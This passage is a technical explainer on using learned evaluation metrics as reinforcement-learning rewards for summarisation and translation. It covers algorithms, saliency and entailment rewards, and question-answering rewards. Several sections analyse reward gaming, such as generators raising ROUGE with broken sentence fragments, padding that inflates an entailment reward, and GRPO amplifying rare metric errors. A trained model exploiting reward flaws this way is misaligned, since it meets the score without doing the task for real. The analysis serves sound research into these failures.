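# Learned evaluation metrics as reinforcement-learning rewards for summarisation and translation

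## What is a learned metric, and how does it train a generator?

Automatic summarisation condenses a document into a short text that keeps its main content, and machine translation renders a text in another language. In both tasks, a neural network called the generator reads the source text and produces the output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Human readers judge the output best, but their judgments are slow and expensive to collect, so developers rely on metrics, which are programs that score an output with a number. A metric can be a fixed formula or a trained model, and the second kind is called a learned metric. Since about 2018, researchers have also used learned metrics as rewards in reinforcement learning. The generator produces an output, the metric scores it, and an update makes the generator more or less likely to produce that output again. This training usually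 raises the scores, but whether the text also improves depends on what the metric measures and how strongly the training optimises for it.

The fixed formulas count shared words. ROUGE, the usual metric for summaries, measures recall, the fraction of a human-written reference that reappears in the output. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. Many papers report an average of recall and precision, which is the fraction of the output that appears in the reference. BLEU, the usual metric for translations, is based on precision. It calculates the fraction of the output's word sequences that occur in the reference, for lengths one to four, then takes the geometric mean of the four fractions and lowers the score if the output is shorter than the reference. For example, if the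 reference is "the minister resigned on Friday after the vote" and the output is "the minister resigned on Friday after a vote", seven of the reference's eight words reappear, so ROUGE-1 recall is 7/8.

ROUGE-2: the output contains 5 of the reference's 7 word pairs, so the score is 5/7 ≈ 0.71.

BLEU: (7/8 × 5/7 × 4/6 × 3/5)^(1/4) = (1/4)^(1/4) ≈ 0.71, with no deduction for length, since both texts have eight words.

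Put "no vote" in place of "a vote" and neither score moves.

Ordinary training makes no use of either formula. The generator sees pairs of sources *x* and human-written outputs *y\**, and training adjusts its parameters θ so that each next word of the human text becomes more probable, given the words before it:

$$L_{XE} = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y^*_t \mid y^*_{<t}, x)$$

Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, identified two faults in this recipe. The first, which they called exposure bias, is that the generator only continues human text during training but continues its own text in use, so its mistakes accumulate. The second is that the loss applies to single words while the evaluation applies to the whole text. Gradient-based training cannot fix this by using BLEU or ROUGE as the loss, because it needs a quantity that changes smoothly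 with the parameters, and a count of matching words changes in jumps. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it needs only the value of the score, not its derivative. For the same reason, a researcher can replace the BLEU or ROUGE formula with a neural network of any kind.

### Where a metric's knowledge comes from

Some learned metrics are models borrowed from other tasks. Pasunuru and Bansal (2018), in *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, borrowed two. The first is a keyphrase detector, which estimates how likely each word is to be salient, or important to the document. They trained it on a reading-comprehension dataset in which people had marked the answers to questions about Wikipedia passages, assuming that phrases worth asking about are worth keeping. They then used its probabilities as weights inside ROUGE. The second is an entailment classifier,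 which estimates the probability that one text entails another, meaning that if the first is true, the second must be too. A model can learn this from existing large collections of labelled sentence pairs. Question-answering systems can serve in a similar way: a summary scores well if the system can answer questions about the document from the summary alone. Nobody has to rate summaries to train these borrowed models, but each model measures only one property, and somebody has to argue that the property amounts to quality.

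Other metrics learn from human ratings of outputs. BLEURT (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) takes a reference and an output and predicts the rating a person would give. It consists of BERT, a pretrained language model, with one linear layer on top, and is trained to minimise the squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. Ratings are scarce (a few thousand is typical), so Sellam and colleagues first trained the model on about 6.5 million synthetic pairs. They made these pairs by damaging or paraphrasing 1.8 million Wikipedia segments, and labelled them automatically with BLEU, ROUGE, an entailment classifier and other signals. A learned metric may therefore be trained partly to predict the scores of older formulas. On the 2017 edition of WMT, an annual translation competition, BLEURT's average correlation with human ratings was 0.82, against 0.48 for BLEU computed sentence by sentence.

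COMET (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) adds the source text as a third input and has two versions. The estimator version predicts a number, such as the amount of editing a translation needs or a score that weights minor, major and critical errors at 1, 5 and 10. The ranking version learns from pairs of translations in which people preferred one. Training places the preferred translation closer to the source and the reference than the other one in the model's internal space.

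Preference-trained reward models learn from choices between outputs rather than ratings on a scale. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), labellers picked the best of four outputs for the same input, and the reward model learned to give the chosen output the highest score. Summarisation was among the first applications of this kind of metric, which chatbot developers later adopted.

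Metrics also differ in what they compare the output with. BLEURT and the original form of COMET are reference-based, meaning they compare it with a human-written version. Pasunuru and Bansal's entailment reward is also reference-based, since it measures whether the human-written summary entails the generated one. A reference-free metric needs only the source and the output. In translation this is called quality estimation, and preference-trained reward models are usually reference-free too. A reference-free reward makes it possible to train on any text in the source language. *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) relied on this to run its reward stage on monolingual text alone. But a reference-free score can't check the output against a human version.

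### From a score to an update

Whatever its origin, the metric supplies a proxy reward, which is the number that training maximises. The true reward is the human judgement that the proxy stands in for. *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) uses these terms. The procedure below never uses the true reward.

Training goes as follows. The generator, which reinforcement-learning papers call the policy, samples an output *y* for a source *x*: it draws each word at random according to its own probabilities. The metric scores the finished output, giving *r*(*x*, *y*). The algorithm subtracts a baseline *b*, a rough estimate of the score to expect for this source. If the difference is positive, the update raises the probability of every word in the sample; if negative, it lowers them. The goal is to maximise the expected score, and the REINFORCE algorithm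 estimates the gradient of the corresponding loss from samples:

$$\nabla_\theta L_{RL} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[(r(x,y) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The metric appears here only as a multiplier. Ranzato and colleagues point out that this is close to ordinary training. The update has the same form as in next-word prediction, except that the generator's own sampled word replaces the human's word and the factor *r* − *b* sets the direction and size of the step. A single number covers the whole output, so if a summary scores badly because of one false name, the words around the name lose probability too. Only averaging over many samples separates the effect of the false name from that of the surrounding words.

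The baseline looks like a fudge but does no harm to the average. As long as *b* does not depend on the sampled output, its contribution to the expected gradient is

$$b \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y \mid x) = b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

because probabilities always sum to one. What it changes is the noise. Without a baseline, a metric that returns only positive numbers would push up every sample, good or bad, and learning would depend on the good ones getting pushed slightly harder.

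Ranzato and colleagues estimated the baseline with a small regression model that they trained alongside the generator. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, found something simpler. Their self-critical baseline is the score of the generator's own greedy output, the text it produces when it takes the most probable word at each step:

$$b = r(x, \hat{y}), \qquad \hat{y}_t = \arg\max_w\, p_\theta(w \mid \hat{y}_{<t}, x)$$

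If the greedy summary scores 0.35 and a sampled one 0.42, the multiplier is +0.07 and the sample becomes more probable. A sample that scores 0.30 gets −0.05 and becomes less probable. Training therefore favours only samples that score higher than the generator's own greedy output. On captions, self-critical training raised CIDEr, a word-overlap metric for that task, to 106.3, compared with 90.9 for next-word training and 104.9 for Ranzato and colleagues' method. Summarisation researchers soon adopted the technique, with ROUGE as the reward. *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* (Luo, 2020) later reported better results from a different baseline, with no extra computation.

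This training doesn't work on an untrained generator, because with a vocabulary of around 10,000 words or more, it almost never produces a sentence worth rewarding. Ranzato and colleagues could not get plain REINFORCE to converge in reasonable time. Their method, MIXER, starts with a generator already trained on next-word prediction and introduces reinforcement learning gradually, first for the last two or three words of each output and eventually for all of them. ROUGE-2 rose from 13.01 to 16.22 on news headlines, and BLEU rose from 17.74 to 20.73 on German–English subtitles. In both cases, the metric that improved was the one used as the reward. When they trained the headline generator on ROUGE-2 and measured BLEU, it scored 5.80, below the 8.16 of a generator trained without any reward. Ranzato and colleagues took this as showing the importance of optimising the metric used for testing,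 but it is at least as natural to read it as a warning that the improvement was narrow.

Later work mostly starts from a trained generator as well, and adds a term that keeps it from wandering off. Pasunuru and Bansal used a mixed loss,

$$L_{mixed} = \gamma L_{RL} + (1-\gamma) L_{XE}$$

with γ between 0 and 1. The likelihood term goes on rewarding the generator for predicting human text, which in their view preserves readability while the reward term raises the score. It also requires references, even when the metric does not.

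The KL-penalised objective needs only a frozen copy of the starting model, π₀. Writing π_θ for the generator in training, it maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\,r(x,y) - \beta\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x)\big)\big]$$

The difference of logarithms, averaged over samples, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β sets how heavily that divergence is penalised. The summarisation experiments in *REBEL* (2024), on Reddit posts, set β at 0.05, so a summary that has become 100 times as probable as it was under the starting model loses 0.05 × ln 100 ≈ 0.23 points of reward. This penalty has little effect if the metric's scores for rival summaries differ by several points, but a strong one if they differ by a tenth of a point. The effect of β therefore depends on the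 scale of the metric, and Pang and colleagues call β hard to tune. The experiments in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025), also on Reddit posts, accordingly compare algorithms over a range of coefficients, by how much reward each obtains for a given divergence.

### Other ways to use the score

Minimum risk training came to neural translation at about the same time as MIXER. Instead of judging one sample against a baseline, it takes a set of candidate translations and minimises their expected loss, or risk:

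$$R(\theta) = \sum_{y} Q_\theta(y \mid x)\,\Delta(y, y^*)$$

Here Δ is the negative of a metric score, and *Q* is the generator's probability, rescaled so that the candidates' probabilities sum to one. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, give an example with three candidates whose losses are −1.0, −0.3 and −0.5. If the generator assigns them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the worst candidate is the most likely and the risk is −0.50. Shifting the probabilities to 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 lowers the risk to −0.83. In practice, they sampled 100 candidates per sentence, included the human reference in the set, and found that sampling more helped little. They used BLEU for Δ, but the method works with any score. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023) later used it to study how automatic metrics behave as training targets.

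Best-of-*n* does not train the generator. It samples *n* outputs, scores each one and keeps the highest-scoring. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes the procedure as a mildly optimised policy. Its output distribution differs from the unselected model's by a KL divergence of ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 0.64 for *n* = 4 and only 3.17 for *n* = 64. The method can only return text that the starting model wrote, which limits both the gain and the damage. Every time it is used, the model must generate *n* summaries to deliver one.

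Fine-tuning on the best-scored samples turns that selection into a permanent change to the generator. In RAFT, the version that He and colleagues used, the generator writes eight translations of each source sentence, the metric picks one, and the generator trains on the chosen translations by ordinary next-word prediction. The cycle then repeats with the updated generator. He and colleagues report that this simple method is more stable than the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. However, the generator doesn't train on the rejected samples, so it never learns that a particular output was bad, only that another was better. Repetition with fresh samples also seems to matter. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) tested this on mathematics problems, keeping the samples with correct answers. Sampling from the current model worked clearly better than sampling only from the initial one, but only later in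 training, once the two had diverged.

The standard algorithm in question is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). It takes its baseline from a value model, a second network of about the generator's size that predicts the eventual reward from a partial output, and it limits how far the generator's probabilities can move in one update. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, drops the value model. It samples a group of outputs for the same source and compares them with one another. Each output's advantage, the multiplier that *r* − *b* provided above, is its score minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

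$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose four summaries of one article score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation √0.05 ≈ 0.224, so the advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Every token in a summary gets that summary's advantage as its multiplier. The KL term is part of the loss, not the reward. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these methods, GRPO removes one of the three sets of model weights that PPO holds in memory, but usually draws far more samples per prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64. Translation can work with fewer samples. Attia and Fikri (2026), in *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning*, used groups of four, with a word- and character-overlap score as the reward.

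Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages would have been exactly the same if the four summaries had scored 0.50, 0.52, 0.54 and 0.56. The advantages depend only on the order and relative spacing of the scores within a group, not on their size, so a difference too small to mean anything affects the generator's training as much as a large one. The advantages are zero only when all the scores are equal.

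### Why an accurate metric may still be a poor target

Researchers validate a metric on existing outputs, typically by checking whether it orders pairs of translations as human raters did. The best of Rei and colleagues' three COMET models ordered about 71% of English–German pairs correctly (a correlation of 0.427, in a measure that counts agreements minus disagreements), against 62% for BLEU. These were the easy pairs, because the competition's organisers had removed every pair whose human ratings lay within 25 points of each other on a 100-point scale. Training is harder because the metric has to compare several samples from one generator for the same source, and many of those will differ by much less than 25 points.

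Metrics have since become more accurate, which helps, but it does not solve the other problem, that the outputs change. Sellam and colleagues already worried about a slow form of this, which they called quality drift. A metric trained on ratings of 2015 systems may fail to tell the best systems of 2019 apart. Those translation systems improved for reasons unrelated to the metric, whereas in reinforcement learning the outputs change because of the metric. Pang and colleagues explain that each update alters the distribution of texts the generator produces, which creates new opportunities to exploit errors in the reward, including errors that the validation data could not have revealed.

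Training a generator against a metric can amplify the metric's rare errors. Suppose a metric overrates an odd kind of output that makes up one in a thousand of the texts in its validation set. The flaw can lower the metric's accuracy there by at most a tenth of a percentage point, so nobody will notice it. Now suppose the generator produces one such output in a group of four, and the other three get the same lower score. GRPO gives the odd output an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58 each, however small the gap in scores. The odd kind of output becomes more probable, so it appears in more groups and is reinforced again. Once all four samples share the flaw, it no longer makes their scores differ, and only the KL term in the update can counteract it.

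Pang and colleagues think changing the algorithm would not help much, because any method that finds high-scoring outputs will also find those that score high by mistake. Methods differ in how far they move the generator from its starting point, and He and colleagues saw translation quality fall while the reward was still rising. A KL penalty limits this distance, but distance is only loosely related to the metric's error. A short move into a region with no rated outputs can do more harm than a long move among texts the metric scores correctly. Pang and colleagues conclude that a learned reward can reliably improve a generator only while the sampled texts stay within the distribution of the metric's training data.

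## What did saliency and entailment scores add to word-overlap rewards?

A generator trained on ROUGE alone gets higher ROUGE scores but writes worse summaries. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) showed this on CNN/Daily Mail, a collection of about 312,000 online news articles with short human-written summaries. The paper compared three versions of one generator. The first was trained only on next-word prediction. The second started from the first and continued with self-critical training, with ROUGE-L as the reward. The third combined both kinds of training in the mixed loss that Pasunuru and Bansal later adopted. For 100 test articles, five people scored each summary from 1 to 10 for readability and for relevance, meaning how well it captured the important parts of the article.

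| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward alone | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed loss | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The ROUGE-only generator scored highest on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L, but the readers judged it worst. Its most common fault was ending summaries with short, broken sentences. Its summary of a report on the racing driver Jenson Button began sensibly but ended with fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." That summary still scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, against 41.58 for the one from a model trained by next-word prediction. ROUGE-L allows gaps between matched words, so a fragment like "Lewis Hamilton has" can raise the score even if the sentence is never finished. Using ROUGE-2 as the reward replaced this fault with another,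 as summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

Paulus and colleagues set the mixing weight γ at 0.9984, which leaves the likelihood term a weight of 0.0016. This weighting partly corrects for a difference in scale. The reward term is multiplied by the gap between two ROUGE scores, which is usually small and changes sign from sample to sample, while the likelihood term always favours the human text. The small likelihood weight was enough to restore readability, though it lowered ROUGE-L by about two points. In the human ratings, the mixed version led next-word prediction by only about 0.3 points, and they report no significance test for the difference.

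The mixed loss made summaries more readable but didn't fix their content. Its summary of the Button article includes the sentence "Button was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain", which is grammatical but makes no sense. That summary still scored higher on ROUGE-1 than the one from next-word prediction. ROUGE doesn't distinguish important words from filler, or a true sentence from a false one built from the same words. Pasunuru and Bansal designed a reward to address each problem.

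### Weighting the matches by saliency

Their first reward, ROUGESal, is ROUGE-L with each word weighted by the keyphrase detector's estimate of its saliency. The detector is a small neural network that reads one sentence at a time. Its training data is SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia articles, in which only words inside a marked answer count as salient. These answers average 3.2 words.

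ROUGESal replaces the word counts in ROUGE-L's recall and precision with sums of the saliency weights η:

$$R^s = \frac{\sum_{w \in \text{matched}} \eta(w)}{\sum_{w \in \text{reference}} \eta(w)}, \qquad P^s = \frac{\sum_{w \in \text{matched}} \eta(w)}{\sum_{w \in \text{output}} \eta(w)}$$

The reward is an average of the two. For multi-sentence summaries, the matched words are those that each reference sentence shares, in the same order, with any sentence of the output.

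Take the reference "the minister resigned on Friday after the vote" again, with two possible outputs:

- "the minister resigned on Friday after **a** vote"
- "the minister resigned on **Monday** after the vote"

Each output matches seven of eight words, so both have an ordinary ROUGE-L of 7/8 ≈ 0.88, although only the second has the day wrong. Suppose the network assigns these invented weights: 0.7 to a weekday, 0.6 to "minister", 0.4 to "vote", 0.3 to "resigned" and 0.1 to every other word. The weights in the reference add up to 2.4. The first output misses a word with weight 0.1 and scores 2.3/2.4 ≈ 0.96. The second misses one with weight 0.7 and scores 1.7/2.4 ≈ 0.71. In self-critical training, that difference of 0.25 can make the update discourage a sample that would otherwise have had no effect.

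The weighting does not help with every error. "The minister resigned on Friday after **no** vote" also scores 0.96 if "no" gets the same weight as "a". That is likely, because people rarely mark "no" as the answer to a question about a passage.

The network also does poorly at its own task, identifying the answer in held-out SQuAD data with an accuracy of 16.87%. Some errors are unavoidable, because the network sees the sentence without the question, and most sentences could answer several questions. The weights may still be useful if they merely separate names, dates and numbers from function words. But a much simpler method, such as weighting words by how rare they are, could do that too, and Pasunuru and Bansal report no comparison with one.

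### Rewarding sentences that the reference entails

The second reward, Entail, uses the entailment classifier, which was trained on sentence pairs from SNLI and Multi-NLI. It classified 74.50% of held-out Multi-NLI pairs correctly, close to the best models of the time. For each sentence of the generated summary, the classifier estimates the probability that the reference summary entails it, and the reward starts from the average of these probabilities. The classifier should give "after no vote" a low probability, however many words match.

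Pasunuru and Bansal justify comparing the summary with the reference rather than the article by transitivity. If the article entails the reference and the reference entails the summary, then the article entails the summary. They also tried the article as the premise, but the results were worse, probably because the classifier had never trained on such long texts. With the reference as the premise, however, a sentence can be true to the article and still earn no reward because the reference leaves that fact out. Entail therefore rewards choosing the same content as the human writer as much as it rewards accuracy.

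Used alone, the average would favour very short sentences, which are easy to entail because they claim so little. Pasunuru and Bansal therefore multiply it by a length ratio:

$$\text{Entail} = \text{average entailment probability} \times \frac{\text{tokens in the generated summary}}{\text{tokens in the reference}}$$

With the eight-word reference above, "the minister resigned" might get a probability of 0.96, but its reward is only 0.96 × 3/8 = 0.36. A full-length paraphrase with a probability of 0.80 gets a reward of 0.80. However, the published formula puts no upper limit on the length ratio, so a twelve-word output with a probability of 0.60 gets 0.60 × 12/8 = 0.90, more than the better paraphrase. Padding therefore raises the reward as long as the probability falls by a smaller factor than the length grows.

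Pasunuru and Bansal train on two rewards by alternating between them. One mini-batch (the small set of examples behind a single update) uses the first reward, with the greedy summary's score on that reward as the baseline, and the next mini-batch does the same with the second. They present this as a way to avoid choosing weights for a combined score. But over many small steps, alternating is nearly the same as training on the unweighted sum of the two rewards, so the reward whose scores vary more has more influence. They also still tuned γ, using 0.9985 for plain ROUGE, 0.9995 for ROUGESal with or without Entail, and 0.9999 for Entail with or without ROUGE.

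### How much the new rewards added

All of their models are versions of the pointer-generator of See, Liu and Manning (2017), a summariser that can copy words directly from the article and has a mechanism to discourage repetition. The reinforcement stage used only 5,000 articles, less than 2% of the training data. The table gives the results on CNN/Daily Mail. METEOR is another overlap metric, which also counts synonyms and different forms of a word as matches.

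| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | 39.41 | 17.33 | 36.07 | 18.27 |
| ROUGE | 39.99 | 17.72 | 36.66 | 18.93 |
| Entail | 39.53 | 17.51 | 36.44 | 20.15 |
| ROUGESal | 40.36 | 17.97 | 37.00 | 19.84 |
| ROUGE + Entail | 40.37 | 17.89 | 37.13 | 19.94 |
| ROUGESal + Entail | 40.43 | 18.00 | 37.10 | 20.02 |

The two new rewards together raised ROUGE-L by 1.03 points over next-word prediction, but the ordinary ROUGE reward alone had already raised it by 0.59. The remaining 0.44 is statistically significant but small. The gains from the two rewards also overlap, since replacing ROUGE with ROUGESal when Entail is already in use changes no score by more than 0.11 points and slightly lowers ROUGE-L. Pasunuru and Bansal describe ROUGESal with Entail as the best overall, but ROUGE with Entail is practically as good and needs no saliency network.

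The results are more favourable on METEOR, where the full combination scores 1.09 points higher than the ROUGE reward and Entail alone scores higher still. However, METEOR gives recall more weight than precision, and the length ratio in Entail favours longer summaries, which tend to recall more of the reference. Length could therefore account for some of the gain, but the paper does not report the summary lengths needed to check this.

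The largest improvement came on DUC-2002, a different collection of news articles, with no further training. ROUGE-L there was 32.19 for next-word prediction, 32.72 for the ROUGE reward and 35.52 for ROUGESal with Entail, and METEOR rose from 14.50 with the ROUGE reward to 16.47 with ROUGESal and Entail. This is encouraging because a generator that had only learned the habits of CNN/Daily Mail's summary writers should lose its advantage on another collection. Pasunuru and Bansal interpret the gain as evidence that saliency and entailment skills transfer. However, they tested only the full combination, so we cannot tell which reward transferred, and length could again explain the gain.

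Human readers compared 100 pairs of summaries, each with one summary from the model trained on the full combination of rewards and one from See and colleagues' original pointer-generator, which used no reinforcement learning. They found the full combination's summary more relevant in 55 cases and the pointer-generator's in 34, with 11 ties. For readability, the split was 54 to 33, with 13 ties. If readers had no preference, splits this uneven would occur about 3% of the time, so the preference is probably real. But this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the new rewards from that of reinforcement learning in general. Paulus and colleagues had already found that an ordinary ROUGE reward with the mixed loss slightly raised human ratings. A comparison with the ROUGE-trained model would have isolated the contribution of saliency and entailment, but the readers did not make one.

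Pasunuru and Bansal also checked whether each reward improved the property it targeted. Two of the three saliency checks used the saliency network itself. The share of the reference's salient words that reappeared in the summary rose from 28.80% with the ROUGE reward to 30.86% with the ROUGESal reward, and the ROUGESal score rose from 43.05% to 46.56%. Training on a score should raise that score, so these gains show little more than that the optimisation worked.

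The third check is better evidence because it includes a comparison with the ROUGE reward and uses a list of important items that does not depend on the saliency network. The list comes from the answers to fill-in-the-blank questions in CNN/Daily Mail, which began as a reading-comprehension dataset. Summaries contained 59.36% of the answers after next-word prediction, 60.67% after training on ROUGE and 64.66% after training on ROUGESal, so the saliency weights account for about three quarters of the gain over next-word prediction. The check measures whether summaries mention important items, not whether their claims about them are true. The ROUGESal model also wrote fewer new phrases than the ROUGE-trained one (9.50% of its four-word sequences did not occur in the article, against 10.23%), probably because it copied more names and other salient material, as Pasunuru and Bansal suggest.

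Unlike the saliency reward, the entailment reward was checked only with its own classifier. The average entailment score was 27.21% for next-word prediction, 28.23% for the ROUGE reward and 28.98% for the Entail reward. More than half of the increase came with the ROUGE reward, which does not measure entailment. There is thus reasonably good evidence that saliency weighting improved content selection, but only weak evidence that the entailment reward made summaries more accurate.

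### How content selection is rewarded now

Plain ROUGE is still used as a reward. *LexLattice* (2026) averages three ROUGE scores to train a system that selects whole paragraphs from a document. This use is safer than the one in 2017, because a system that copies paragraphs has little opportunity to produce sentence fragments. For generators that write their own text, researchers have kept looking for rewards that measure content more directly. *A Multi-Document Coverage Reward for RELAXed Multi-Document Summarization* (Parnell, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi, 2022) proposed a reward based on how well a summary covers a set of documents.

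Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization*, also summarise sets of documents, but their reward compares topics instead of words. A language model with 0.5 billion parameters generates the summaries. A model with 7 billion parameters lists five or ten topic phrases for each source document and five for the generated summary. An embedding model turns each phrase into a vector, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar the phrases are. Coverage is the average similarity between each document topic and the closest summary topic. Precision is the average similarity between each summary topic and the closest document topic. The reward is the harmonic mean of the two, averaged over the documents, and needs no reference summary.

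For example, suppose a document's topics are "storm damage", "school closures" and "insurance claims", and the summary's are "storm damage" and "school reopening". If the best matches for the document's topics are 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3, coverage is 0.67. The summary's topics have best matches of 1.0 and 0.7, so precision is 0.85 and the reward is 0.75. Omitting the insurance claims rightly lowers the reward. But school closures and school reopening are similar topics, so the reward falls only slightly even though the summary may contradict the document.

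A second reward keeps the summary near a target length, because summaries in early trials were up to five times that length. GRPO then trains the generator on a weighted sum of the two rewards, with eight summaries per group. Li and colleagues tested the method on Multi-News, whose sources are news articles, and Multi-XScience, where the task is to write a scientific paper's related-work paragraph from abstracts. The figures are geometric means of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L.

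| Training of the 0.5-billion-parameter model | Multi-News | Multi-XScience |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.31 | 11.19 |
| Preference-trained reward model | 15.58 | 10.25 |
| Topic reward | 20.20 | 13.86 |
| Next-word prediction on references | 23.18 | 17.72 |
| ROUGE reward | 21.61 | 17.43 |
| Topic + ROUGE reward | 23.40 | 17.71 |

Without any references, the topic reward brought the small model slightly above the untrained 7-billion-parameter model (19.91 and 13.26). The comparison with the preference-trained reward model is less impressive than it looks, because Li and colleagues gave that model the topic phrases instead of the full documents, an input it was not built for. They did this because scoring full documents took over 20 seconds per example. Every reinforcement-learning run also included the length reward, and they varied only the topic score in their ablations, so some of the improvement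 over the untrained model may come from better length control.

Adding topics to the ROUGE reward gained 1.79 points on Multi-News and 0.28 on Multi-XScience. The 2018 human evaluation lacked this comparison, although here it rests on automatic scores. Ordinary next-word training on the references did about as well on ROUGE as the combined reward, but more than 3% of its outputs failed to form coherent sentences. The topic score appears to track something useful. When Li and colleagues sampled eight summaries from the untrained model and kept the one with the highest topic score, ROUGE rose from 14.31 to 15.92 on Multi-News, with no training that could have exploited the score.

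The other evidence is closely tied to what the reward measures. GPT-4.1 compared pairs of summaries and preferred the topic-trained generator to the one trained on references, by 64 to 36 or 57 to 43 on Multi-News, depending on which summary came first, and by wider margins on Multi-XScience. But it was asked only which summary was more topically aligned with the sources, the property that training had rewarded. Human annotators rated the topic phrases for ten documents, not the summaries. Two of the researchers read 200 summaries to look for reward gaming and found no excessive repetition of topic words. This rules out the crudest way of raising the score, but summaries could still cover all the right topics while making false claims.

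*MMLDSum-LLM* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) returns to rewarding keywords, this time in summaries of long documents with images. Keyword coverage makes up 0.5 of the reward, agreement with the image captions 0.2, ROUGE 0.15 and length 0.15. A grammatical parser and word-frequency statistics pick the keywords, instead of a learned saliency network like the one from 2018. Zhang and colleagues prefer fixed rules because they consider language models costly and unstable as rewards. They also warn that rewarding keyword coverage alone leads to longer summaries full of peripheral names, and rely on the other three parts of the reward to prevent this.

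Two evaluation measures were not part of the reward: scores from language-model judges, and a count of individual factual claims shared with the reference summary. For a 7-billion-parameter generator, adding GRPO to ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of the reference's claims that appeared in the summary from 0.46 to 0.54, while the share of the summary's claims that the reference supported stayed about the same (0.69 and 0.70). This gain in coverage without a loss of precision is stronger evidence of improvement than a rise in keyword coverage would be. However, a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the reference summaries, and no experiment removes one part of the reward at a time, so the contribution of the keywords is unknown.

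Other recent rewards measure what a reader could recover from the summary instead of comparing words or topics. In *SUMONE* (2026), a frozen model uses the summary to reconstruct hidden blocks of the original text, a language-model judge scores the precision and recall of the reconstruction, and the reward subtracts a penalty for length. *MaxIM* (2026) tests summaries by having a frozen model answer multiple-choice questions from the summary alone.

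## Can question answering serve as a reward for summaries?

The multiple-choice test in *MaxIM* has forerunners going back to at least 2018. What such a test measures depends on where its questions come from. Take this invented article:

> Transport minister Anna Berg resigned on Friday after parliament rejected her plan to raise rail fares. Her deputy, Omar Lind, will run the ministry until the election in June.

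Suppose the important questions are "What did parliament reject?" and "Who will run the ministry until the election?", and there are two candidate summaries:

- Short: "Transport minister Anna Berg resigned on Friday."
- Long: "Anna Berg resigned on Monday after parliament rejected her plan to raise rail fares, and Omar Lind will run the ministry until June."

The short summary answers neither question and the long one answers both, so if the reward is the share of correct answers, they score 0 and 1. But the long summary has the day wrong, and neither question detects this error.

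To catch the error, the questions have to come from the summary. The long summary yields three questions, which ask when Berg resigned, what parliament rejected and who will run the ministry. A model answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the article. For the first question, the summary gives "Monday" and the article gives "Friday". The other answers match, so the score is 2/3. The short summary yields only the question of when Berg resigned. Both answers are "Friday", so it scores 1.

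Questions from the article test coverage, while questions from the summary test faithfulness, or whether the article supports everything the summary says. A human-written reference can replace the article in either test, but a low score then means something different.

| Questions come from | Answers come from | A low score means that the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Generated summary | lacks content the human writer chose |
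| Article | Generated summary | lacks content found in the article |
| Generated summary | Article | makes claims the article does not support |
| Generated summary | Reference | makes claims absent from the reference, true or false |

A generator can raise a coverage score by packing in more content, accurate or not, and a faithfulness score by claiming very little.

### Questions from the reference

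In *Reinforced Extractive Summarization with Question-Focused Rewards*, Arumae and Liu (2018) trained an extractive summariser, which selects words from the article. They turned each sentence of the reference summary into a cloze question by blanking out one word, as in "The first vials of an ____ vaccine should land in Liberia Friday". The missing word was either a name or the sentence's grammatical root, usually its main verb. A small neural network took the selected words and the question and assigned a probability to each candidate answer.

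Their second paper, Arumae and Liu (2019), *Guiding Extractive Summarization with Question-Answering Rewards*, uses much the same reward on longer inputs. Let *y_t* be 1 if the summariser selects word *t* of the article and 0 otherwise. The reward has four parts:

$$R = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log P(e_k^* \mid y, Q_k) + w_1\,\frac{U(y,y^*)}{|y^*|} - w_2\sum_{t\ge 2}|y_t - y_{t-1}| - w_3\left|\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t y_t - \delta\right|$$

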